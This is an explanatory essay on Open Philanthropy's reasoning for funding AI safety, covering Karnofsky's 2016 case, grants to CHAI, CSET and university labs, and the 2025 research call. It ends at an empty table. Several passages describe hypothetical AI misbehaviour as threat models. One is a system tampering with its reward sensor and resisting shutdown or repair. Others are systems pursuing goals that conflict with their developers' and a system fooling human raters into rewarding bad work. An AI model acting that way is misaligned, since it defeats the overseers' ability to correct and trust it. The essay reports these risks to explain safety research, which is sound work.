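# Open Philanthropy's stated rationale for funding academic AI safety research

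## Why Open Philanthropy chose AI safety in 2016

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organisation that researches where charitable money could do the most good and recommends grants. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures pays for most of the grants, and Tuna and Moskovitz have given away over $4 billion with the organisation's help, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). The staff first choose causes by three tests: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already receives) and tractability (how much more money could achieve). Specialists in each cause then look for grants and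 argue for them in internal papers, and senior leaders approve or reject each recommendation.

Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving, reflects a wider circle of donors. For most of its history the organisation worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (*The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), but by early 2025 other philanthropists had become a core part of the work, and outsiders kept confusing Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion, more than $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The old name, chosen in 2014, also suggested more openness than the organisation maintained as it grew. In the early years staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which left a long and useful public record of how the organisation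 decided to fund AI safety.

The central document is *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would place a larger "bet" on this cause that year than on any other. This meant committing mostly senior staff time. Few grants were ready to make, and Karnofsky wanted to lay the groundwork for later years, with a formal review after about twelve months. He then discussed the three tests in turn.

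### Importance

Karnofsky's argument depends on the concept of "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added a more detailed one that AI could meet in any of three ways. AI could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for over half of the world's wages. Or an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition directly. A system without a humanlike mind could qualify, even if it excelled in only a few areas of science and was useless at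 everything else, so the term covers more than "artificial general intelligence" does.

He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would give at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%.

Karnofsky relied little on published evidence for this estimate. A 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but Karnofsky thought the respondents had answered off the cuff. He gave more weight to long technical discussions with the machine learning researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, the movement devoted to doing as much good as possible.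 (Amodei and Olah later helped to found the AI company Anthropic.) With three other early-career researchers, they drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in machines. The list did not look especially long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. The group's combined views suggested a probability of 10% or more. Karnofsky acknowledged that readers could not check this part of his reasoning, because it depended on undocumented conversations and on his trust in the people.

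In September 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that "transformative AI may arrive soon, and the world isn't ready for it".

Karnofsky expected AI to be good for the world on the whole, but he worried about misuse and accidents. Misuse would involve an authoritarian government or a terrorist group getting hold of an enormously powerful technology that AI had made possible. Accidents would involve systems pursuing the goals they were given in ways nobody wanted. He gave the example of DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, which learned by maximising its score. A far more capable system built on the same principle, and acting in the real world, might tamper with the sensor that reports its reward and then resist anyone who tried to switch it off or repair it. This would formally solve the problem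 its designers set, and it might never show up in testing, because only a sophisticated system with a lot of access to the world could do it. Karnofsky guessed that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, since people would take precautions, but thought it likely enough to matter given the stakes. He gave unemployment and inequality lower priority because they would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract other people's attention.

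A modest chance of a distant event can outrank problems that are killing people today when funders compare expected value, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. A month earlier, Open Philanthropy had described "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts that most grants may fail because a few large successes can make up for them. Its essay on the approach treats two $1 million grants as equally good: one that certainly prevents 500 premature deaths, and one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Each grant has an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, or $2,000 per death prevented.

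The table below applies the same arithmetic to AI, only to illustrate it. The 10% and the 1% are Karnofsky's, and every other number is invented. In this example, transformative AI, if it comes, carries a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people, and a funder spends $100 million on research that removes a small share of that risk.

| Chance of transformative AI | Share of the risk removed | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
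|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 50,000 | $2,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 5,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 500 | $200,000 |

In the first row, the speculative programme exactly matches the safe grant. The second row assumes that Karnofsky's minimum estimate is correct, and the third assumes that the research barely helps. Most of the public argument in 2016 was about the first column, but the value in the second can vary far more widely, and Karnofsky did not put a number on it.

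Karnofsky had for years objected to "Pascal's Mugging" arguments, in which a prize is so vast that even a minuscule chance of it is supposed to settle what to do. When he addressed that objection here, he replied that 10% was not minuscule, that he had reached it by investigation, and that he could tell it apart from lower odds. For instance, he gave 5% or less to the prospect that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. His reply works for the chance that the technology arrives, but it doesn't address the chance that a given grant makes the difference, which is one in 20,000 even on the generous first line of the table.

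### Neglectedness

In 2016, companies were spending heavily on AI research and universities had large groups working on it, but hardly any of that effort went into the risks Karnofsky had in mind. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier survey of the field that shares its main title with Karnofsky's essay, found a handful of small institutes. The two best established, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, each ran on about $1 million a year. Their staff had little overlap with experienced machine learning researchers, who had little reason to move into this work because neither the culture nor the institutions of their field rewarded it.

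In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants, and Open Philanthropy also contributed. The institute received about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. By May 2016, however, Musk had shifted his time and much of his funding to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit AI company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

The applications are the best evidence in this part of the case because they show that academics were ready to do such work but lacked funding. They are weaker evidence of commitment, since researchers apply for whatever funding is available, and a call for proposals on almost any subject will attract people who can describe their existing work in its terms. Karnofsky also feared for a while that he was too late, because the publicity that convinced him in 2014 and 2015 might have convinced other donors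 too. He recalled this in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published in September 2016.

### Tractability, and the argument for building a field

Karnofsky's biggest reservation was that transformative AI might be more than a century away. He had long believed that by the time anyone built it, the methods would differ so much from those of the 2010s that early safety work would be irrelevant.

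A new timeline estimate and conversations about technical problems that researchers could start on immediately both influenced Karnofsky. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, current methods were much more likely to resemble the ones that would matter, and a funder acting now had the most at stake in that scenario. The technical problems included teaching a system what people value by letting it observe them, designing learners that do not seize control of their own rewards, and making systems notice when conditions differ from those they trained on. In June, Karnofsky added a reference to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that set out such problems for a machine learning audience.

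The tests are therefore less independent than their separate headings suggest. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were Karnofsky's main source for the timeline, which was half of his answer on tractability, and all three co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. An error in their judgement would have affected several parts of his case.

Karnofsky also wrote that much of the aim was to increase the number of people thinking about the risks, especially people with strong technical backgrounds. This growth could be worthwhile "even if the specific technical, strategic and other work we support" proved useless. Field-building can have this value because a student whose doctorate addresses a problem that turns out not to matter is still, ten years later, a trained researcher who knows the area, has colleagues in it and can recognise the problem that does matter. Fields grow slowly, and companies and governments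 find it hard to pay for work with no result in sight, so Karnofsky thought steady long-term support was among the things philanthropy does best. He had in mind academic centres, workshops and fellowships, and Open Philanthropy made a grant for a centre at Berkeley within months.

Open Philanthropy's argument is reasonable, but it is hard to refute. Even if every safety project funded in 2016 had failed, that would be consistent with hits-based giving, because Open Philanthropy was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and it could count the people trained as a return on field-building. Nor would the absence of transformative AI in 2036 refute its estimate, which put the chance of arrival by then at "at least 10%". The historical examples do not help much to test the argument either. Open Philanthropy cited the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led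 to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill, but these are remembered because they worked. It acknowledged this survivorship bias and answered that there were few enough large philanthropists for the hits to be more than luck.

Still, parts of the case could have been shown to be wrong. Karnofsky wrote that a longer and more varied list of open problems, lower odds from the advisers, or surveys that pointed to much later dates would have pushed the estimate below 10%. The growth of a field can also be measured. Berger's letter cites MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that received its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows. Cohorts now have around 100, and the programme reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

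That is a real result, and a different outcome would have counted against the funder. But the grants pay for headcount almost directly. Headcount shows that Open Philanthropy could build a field, which was in doubt in 2016, but not whether the field has made a catastrophe any less likely. A fair test would require the funder to say beforehand what a well-staffed but useless field would look like, and the 2016 essay does not. It says only that growth will come best if the people supported do "good and plausibly useful work". The current version of the doctrine, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is stricter on single grants: staff forecast the odds of success, track those forecasts, and turn down projects for which they cannot define success. Outsiders wanted a check on the whole portfolio from early on. In December 2016, Peter Wildeford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*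 offered $1,500 for a study to answer the question in its title.

### Sceptics, reservations and the missing experts

Before publishing the essay, Open Philanthropy staff sought views on the plan from AI and machine learning researchers with whom they had no strong relationship, and made a particular effort to find critics. They had requested 35 conversations and held 25 by the time the essay appeared. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs, and the rest were with students and junior researchers. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than expected. A couple of people were highly sceptical, and a few well-known researchers who seemed likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of the others they spoke to had not spent much time on the question and seemed broadly supportive. Staff felt slightly more positive about the plan after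 these conversations.

Slight weight is about right for these conversations. If the ten missing conversations would all have been with firm opponents, roughly a third of the 35 people would have been against, including the couple already counted, and the published account does not rule this out. (Some of the ten may simply not have taken place yet.) The conversations were confidential, so readers cannot check the summary, and a researcher talking to a foundation about its plans to fund AI research has some reason to be agreeable. Such a sample can turn up a decisive objection if one is widely known, and 25 informed people, several of them chosen in the hope that they would disagree, apparently did not raise one. But it cannot show what share of the field agreed, and mild approval from people who had barely considered the matter is weak evidence.

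Karnofsky closed the essay with several reservations. The timeline estimate was debatable, useful work on such a distant danger might be impossible, and preventing catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy. Well-funded AI labs had also said they wanted to reduce the risks, and they might end up covering "essentially all relevant angles", which would make the grants unnecessary. This last reservation bears directly on whether the field is still neglected in 2026, now that AI companies employ their own safety teams.

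Karnofsky's reservation about regulation was that funding could do harm, rather than simply be wasted. He believed that government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably do more harm than good, by slowing useful systems or driving research abroad. He worried that people paid to think about misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, and so hasten such regulation. He proposed funding careful policy analysis anyway, because exaggerated press coverage had already created a real risk of premature rules, and good analysts might well conclude that it was better not to act.

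Another risk was an "echo chamber," in which close advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced Karnofsky's views. In the earlier essay on hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy had said it would disclose relationships to decision-makers, seek out opposing views and ask staff without social ties for their opinion. But it would not put "extremely high weight" on avoiding bubbles, because the best ideas might at first appeal only to people who think alike. Karnofsky mentioned living in the same house as friends with the same interests. The argument for tolerating bubbles may be sound, but it could also protect a mistaken consensus among friends.

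In his September account, Karnofsky describes how much his views had changed. He first heard the argument about AI risk in 2007, from people around MIRI, and for years he thought the most important fact about it was that computer scientists didn't support it. He assumed they had good reasons not to worry and weren't bothering to explain them. By 2012 he had identified a possible reason. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would act as an "agent", choosing and carrying out actions in pursuit of a goal, whereas he expected engineers to build "tools" that report what they find and leave the decision to a person.

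Karnofsky dropped that explanation as he learned more about what AI researchers thought. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and found that most of their colleagues had no considered view of the question. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading textbook on AI, agreed that matching a machine's aims to human values was a real problem, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used the tool argument. After a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015, he considered the matter settled. Progress in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by acting and collecting rewards, also suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that no academic field was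 "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks.

In 2012, Karnofsky counted the lack of expert endorsement against the concern about AI, but by 2016 he took the small number of experts who had worked on it as a sign that the problem was neglected. He had grounds for the change, because he had looked for hidden counterarguments and found none that persuaded him. But he also resolved to give missing endorsements less weight as evidence against an idea in future, which removed a check that had held him back for years. He admitted to some sympathy with people who still thought as he once had. If the experts did not exist, a funder who wanted expert judgement would have to help create them. Academic centres were the first way he suggested of funding the technical work.

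## Two university centres, at Berkeley and Georgetown

In August 2016, three months after Karnofsky's essay, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI does technical research and trains doctoral students. Its founding leader was Stuart Russell, whose concern about AI had helped change Karnofsky's mind. In January 2019, a grant ten times as large went to Georgetown University in Washington for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies policy and briefs officials. With later renewals, the grants to the two centres total about $120 million.

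| Centre | Date | Amount | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.1 million |
| CHAI | 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | $0.1 million |
| CHAI | 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | $2.4 million |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years | $11 million |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | not stated | – |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | 3 years | $13 million |

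CHAI also received money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers. This included $705,000 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*, and a later $1,050,000 for interns, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

### The Berkeley centre

Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for the first Berkeley grant. A centre would make it easier for researchers curious about AI safety to learn about it, discuss it and perhaps move into the field. It would also let people already working on the subject spend more time on it and do better work. Finally, a well-funded centre at a major university would help establish the subject within machine learning, where it had been marginal.

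Russell and seven other professors, from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, had a loose research plan. It listed topics that the centre "may focus on", most of them about how a machine could learn what people want. One was inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a person's behaviour, such as their actions on video, to infer what reward they seem to be pursuing. Other topics were less clearly defined, such as how to give a machine goals that involve "health" or "death" when nobody can fully define either, and what it should conclude from people who are inconsistent.

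Open Philanthropy also cited its impression, from a historical investigation still in progress, that new academic centres were a very common part of philanthropists' successful attempts to build fields. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, published the results a year after the grant in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He concluded that the obvious methods (workshops, fellowships, professorships, centres) "often work". In bioethics, the field he studied most thoroughly, the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute of ethics at Georgetown in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students, and early recruits there wrote two of the field's most influential texts.

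This is weaker evidence than it sounds because it has the same survivorship bias as the funder's historical examples of hits. Muehlhauser drew his candidates largely from collections of philanthropic achievements, then picked those that resembled AI safety and had good written histories, so a centre that opened and quietly closed would rarely appear among them. He also thought that the early funders of bioethics "got lucky" in how much their efforts achieved.

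A different part of his study bears more directly on Berkeley. Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology promoted their ideas to the public before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Muehlhauser found it plausible that the resulting hostility held back both subjects. AI safety had few ties to mainstream machine learning in 2016 and could have gone the same way. Russell was a good person to prevent that. Open Philanthropy considered him more focused on the risks it cared about than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority that it knew of, and it valued his communication skills and his reputation throughout the field. It added that supporting his work in general was likely to be beneficial, however the centre fared.

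Russell estimated that CHAI could use $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later on. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, which was between 56% and 74% of the first-year need and about 16% of the eventual one. He also had around $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military's research agency DARPA and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, but the Leverhulme money was spread over ten years and he had plans for most of the combined money. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for another $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because those awards are very competitive. It knew of nobody else who might soon give a large sum, and understood that Russell would not announce such a centre without one. By that account, there is a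 strong case that CHAI would not have started without the grant, at least in 2016.

Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would consider CHAI's reputation in the field reasonably good. The spending condition was demanding, since nearly half of the $2 million had to come from other sources, but the reputation condition was easy to meet because it required only one favourable adviser. Open Philanthropy did not report the outcome on the pages for its later grants to CHAI. CHAI probably met the spending condition, as its 2019 budget was around $3 million, but the reputation condition depends on the private opinions of advisers whom the funder did not name. A single 50% forecast is consistent with either result, so it would be informative only alongside many others.

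Open Philanthropy's published reasoning then became very short. It said only that CHAI would spend the $200,000 supplement on research by graduate students and postdocs. It justified the 2021 renewal, which more than doubled the yearly rate, in one sentence, saying that a longer commitment and more money would let CHAI expand its research and student training. It did not mention the forecast, or anything the centre had done in its first five years. A funder that already knows a grantee may not need to repeat its whole case, but a renewal is also the first occasion when there is a record to examine.

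### The Georgetown think tank

The CSET grant relied on government officials for its effect, rather than on academics as the CHAI grant did. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its page for the $55 million grant, Open Philanthropy argued that as AI improved, people would call on governments to act more often, through major funding decisions or regulation. Whether those actions did good or harm would depend on details that were difficult to foresee in 2019. A funder cannot sensibly pick a policy and promote it for a decade under those conditions, but it can pay for officials to have good advice when they make their decisions. Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, told Inside Philanthropy, for *Important But Neglected*, that his colleagues had noticed "a lot of demand for advice about AI policy in D.C."

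Open Philanthropy also thought officials were making a mistake described in *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about the report. *Technology Roulette* argues that security officials pursue technological superiority as though it were the same thing as security. A country ahead of every rival can still suffer a terrible accident with its own systems. Its lead can also set off what Danzig calls emergent effects, which belong to a whole system and can't be seen in any one part of it. Open Philanthropy's examples were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits. It counted accidents and emergent effects among the most important risks from advanced AI, and thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make both much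 worse.

The idea for the centre came from its first director, Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Open Philanthropy described him as respected in defence, intelligence and policy circles, unusually attentive to the risks of new technology, and inclined to ask how to do the most good for the money. He had worked in global health and co-founded New Harvest, which promotes animal products made without animals. Open Philanthropy thought he combined these interests with government experience "to a unique degree". His founding team included a former CIA analyst, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, and Helen Toner, previously a research analyst at Open Philanthropy.

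Open Philanthropy admired an earlier example of a funder putting a large sum behind one leader at the start. In *History of Philanthropy Case Study*, Karnofsky (2016) described how the philanthropist Ed Scott committed $25 million over five years to create the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, and recruited Nancy Birdsall to lead it. Several people there thought the size of the commitment had mattered. Good candidates will not leave a secure job for an organisation that may not be able to pay them in two years, and think tanks without such money often end up doing short contracts for whoever is paying. Open Philanthropy said it made the CSET grant so big partly because a new centre needs a long commitment.

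Open Philanthropy listed four risks. Advice on advanced AI might be premature, because nobody yet understood the subject well. CSET might prompt early and harmful regulation by drawing attention to AI and security, a worry Karnofsky had raised in 2016 about policy work. New organisations run into unforeseen problems. A great deal also depended on Matheny. If he left, Open Philanthropy wrote, "we would need to reconsider our support" for CSET's future plans.

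### Matheny's departure

In January 2021 Open Philanthropy added $8 million for general support and again identified Matheny as CSET's leader. He left after a little over two years in the role. On 8 March CSET announced that President Biden had appointed him to posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office, according to Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). FedScoop reported that Dewey Murdick, CSET's director of data science, took over as interim director. By August Murdick was the permanent director. That month Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million over three years, the second-largest grant in the table.

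Open Philanthropy's explanation of the August grant mentions neither Matheny nor Murdick. The money was to "augment" the original support, particularly for work on security and AI. The grant is consistent with the 2019 warning, because Open Philanthropy had promised only to reconsider its support, and it had about five months between the announcement and the new grant to do so. It had good reason to examine the new management closely before committing $39 million, and it had already praised Murdick by name as part of the founding team. Staff most likely did reconsider and were satisfied. But they had told the public that this one event would make them reconsider, and when it happened they did not explain what they had concluded.

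Open Philanthropy's original warning was in tension with one of CSET's stated goals, which was to prepare its staff and affiliates for "key roles within the policy community". Matheny's move to the White House was the risk that Open Philanthropy had most clearly identified, but it was also a prominent example of what its grants were paying for. A think tank that succeeds at placing people in government will keep losing its best people, including its director, so its funders have to be willing to support it after they leave. Open Philanthropy seemed to accept this when it renewed its support, and the centre kept operating. Murdick led it until September 2025, when Toner took over as interim executive director, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025).

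Russell's position was different because a tenured professor can stay for decades, and seven colleagues had signed up with him. Open Philanthropy did not list his leaving as a risk, although the case for the grant relied on his reputation about as heavily as the CSET case relied on Matheny's. Outsiders could check a fair amount of Russell's reputation, since he had written a standard textbook and spoken publicly about AI risk. They could see Matheny's career but not the opinions Open Philanthropy had collected about him. Those conversations were in effect reference checks, and the people consulted spoke on condition that nobody would quote them. This is ordinary practice in hiring and probably the only way to get candid answers, but it means that a $55 million decision rests partly on evidence no critic can examine. Muehlhauser told Inside Philanthropy that the approach was to fund great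 people in the hope that things go better than they otherwise would.

### Looking for results

If CHAI succeeds, it should attract researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else, and produce ideas that the rest of machine learning takes up. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, a 2018 paper by Sören Mindermann, Rohin Shah and colleagues, came out of the centre's early years. In it, the system treats the goal that programmers first write down as evidence of what they meant, and asks them further questions instead of pursuing that goal literally. As a doctoral student at the centre, Shah also started the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser included the newsletter among work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI.

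These are good signs, but Russell and his colleagues would have taught students and published papers without CHAI, including some papers on how machines learn from people. The grant's effect is the difference between the careers their students had and the careers they would have had without it. An evaluator could roughly estimate this by comparing CHAI's students with students of the same professors who started a few years before the centre opened, or with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Open Philanthropy published no such comparison when it renewed the grant.

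When CSET announced the August 2021 renewal, it reported having more than 50 full-time staff and having produced more than 120 reports in under three years. It said former staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and in Congress, and that the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI had cited its research. CSET noted separately that Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, had become the National Security Council's senior director for technology. CSET's work continued after Open Philanthropy's last listed grant. Its annual report (CSET, 2026) says that in 2025 its staff testified to committees of both houses of Congress and examined nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contract awards to see which companies were supplying AI to the military.

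That is a lot of activity for a young think tank, and it shows that officials wanted what CSET offered, though in 2019 it was unclear whether they would. It is weaker evidence that CSET changed who governs or what they decide. Matheny had already run a government research agency, and a new administration might well have hired him wherever he was working. The citations by the National Security Commission on AI also count for less than the others, because Matheny was one of its commissioners. To learn what $102 million achieved, one could compare CSET's alumni with similar people at other think tanks, or look for decisions that officials can trace to a particular briefing.

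Even a proven influence could be harmful. Muehlhauser wrote that for many AI policy goals, his team did not know whether reaching them would be good or bad, which he called "sign uncertainty". His example was a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 per unit. To extend his example, if 15 of those 40 percentage points were instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value would fall to 25 − 15 = 10 units, and the cost would rise to $100,000 per unit.

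The best-known policy linked to CSET raises this problem. Ben Buchanan, one of its founding fellows, took leave from Georgetown to work in Biden's White House and had a leading part in restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The article treats his appointment as a possible conflict of interest, which belongs with the wider accusations of policy capture. Chip controls might reduce risk if they slow a reckless rival and leave more time for safety work, but they might also feed the arms race that Open Philanthropy wanted officials to worry about. CSET's first spring symposium, in 2025, was titled *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, which is close to the outlook Danzig was criticising. A think tank has to address its audience's concerns to get a hearing,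 and CSET has also taken up questions close to its founding funder's concerns, such as what happens when AI automates AI research. But the 2019 grant was meant to make officials less preoccupied with superiority, and counts of reports, citations and appointments do not measure whether it did.

Open Philanthropy had made a fuller assessment before giving the Center for Global Development $3 million in 2016. It reviewed the think tank's record and estimated that it had produced at least ten times as much value for the global poor as it had spent, which Karnofsky called a rough lower bound. The pages for CSET's two renewals, worth $47 million together, contain no comparable estimate. One would have been harder to make, because preventing a catastrophe leaves no outcome to count. Karnofsky (2021) also wrote, in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, that Open Philanthropy had paused its impact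 evaluation work to look for new causes, and expected little progress on it in the year when it renewed both centres.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, also included both centres among its four recommendations for safeguarding the long-term future, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* and *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Because it shares much of Open Philanthropy's outlook, its agreement adds only a little evidence that the centres merit funding.

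Donors with other priorities may provide a better check. In 2021 CSET said that its agreements with Open Philanthropy would fund it until 2025, and CSET's *Funding Policy* still lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor to have given $10 million or more. Open Philanthropy does not appear on the list of 2025 donors under either its old name or its new one. The largest donors that year were Google.org and an individual, Craig Falls, who each gave at least $1 million. Open Philanthropy's first grant had averaged $11 million a year.

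## Grants to university labs and the 2025 request for proposals

Open Philanthropy also paid professors to study AI safety in the labs they already ran. In a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, then its programme officer for AI risk, said that a research field needs professors who can take on students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops, and that it is hard to get any of these without the others. Machine learning departments already employed people with the right skills, so Dewey thought money could help directly. He was much less sure how to build a field of AI strategy, because no academic discipline contained the people it needed. He also wanted to track whether the field was growing, because a funder trying to influence the long-run future cannot repeat the experiment to see what works.

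Dewey described Open Philanthropy's research interests as "a little bit unusual" and hard to communicate, so he preferred to spend time with professors before making large grants. Percy Liang of Stanford received $25,000 in March 2017 to take part in these discussions, and then $1,337,600 over four years. Liang planned to spend about a fifth of his research time on the work, and the money also supported about three graduate students. Open Philanthropy wanted to train younger researchers, make technical progress and establish AI safety as a field. It disagreed with Liang about which problems were most promising, but it left his agenda open and noted that he had once changed Dewey's mind about a line of research that Dewey had doubted. Open Philanthropy later gave the lab another $1.5 million over three years.

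Open Philanthropy (2017) gave $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. This was the full amount that Bengio and two colleagues at McGill University had estimated they could use productively. The grant appealed to Open Philanthropy in large part because many of the most talented machine learning researchers passed through Bengio's lab on their way to other universities or to companies. His group was free to change projects, but Open Philanthropy said it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find promising. A professor who wanted a second grant therefore had a reason to learn the funder's preferences.

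Doctoral students had more freedom, as Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) gave them a "broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable. One of that year's eight fellows, Aidan Gomez, was working on ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, while others studied robustness, fairness or how machines learn from irrational people. The programme committed about $8.6 million to 40 students in five annual classes. The first class had seven students from more than 180 applicants, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018). In 2021 Open Philanthropy chose four from 397. The final class had eleven, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022).

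Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme with a planned budget of $20 million. Under the rules in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe and read the anonymous reviews. NSF reported first awards of $10.9 million to 11 university projects. Much of the money went to established kinds of safety engineering. Several projects concerned self-driving cars, robots or power systems, and only two were mainly about generative AI.

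Very few people at Open Philanthropy handled technical grants in these years. Ajeya Cotra recalled in *New roles on my team* (2023) that Dewey and two colleagues left for other roles in 2021, and that nobody led the programme for a while. Cotra, who began making grants in late 2022, estimated that technical safety had received about $25 million that year, considerably more than in any of the previous several years.

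### The 2025 request

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months, and possibly much more if the applications were good enough. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) covered 21 research areas and was open to both experts and newcomers. Open Philanthropy had issued narrower calls before, one of which led to a $2,937,000 grant for measuring the hacking skills of AI systems, according to its *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*.

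Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks, and to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. (NSF's joint programme had allowed 15 pages for the project description and aimed to answer within six months.) Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, and could pay for computing, a project lasting six months to two years, or the general costs of a nonprofit. New faculty members could ask for money to start a lab, and so could researchers still looking for a faculty job, even if they might go into industry instead. Open Philanthropy encouraged tentative applications because the request was "partly an experiment" to find out how much demand there was.

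Two scenarios shaped the list of topics. In one, AI systems reach roughly human level and can do most of knowledge workers' tasks, possibly within a few years. Some of these systems might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. If companies, governments and armies relied on them, the systems would be in a strong position to pursue those goals. Open Philanthropy called this danger speculative, but thought researchers could already measure how reliably models follow their rules, and could study early forms of the problem in the lab before it became serious.

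The other scenario involves AI far beyond human ability, which might arrive sooner because human-level systems could do AI research themselves. Many safety methods would then fail because they depend on people being able to judge what a system is doing. For example, developers often train models on human ratings, and a system that can fool its raters will get high marks for bad work. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted basic research towards a theory that predicts how AI will behave in new situations. It acknowledged in a footnote to an earlier version, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), that basic research often takes years or even decades to produce usable techniques, but thought there might still be enough time.

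Open Philanthropy starred eight topics that it was especially eager to fund and put a dagger beside three that would face a high bar. It left the other ten unmarked.

| Cluster | Broad subject | Favoured | Unmarked | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
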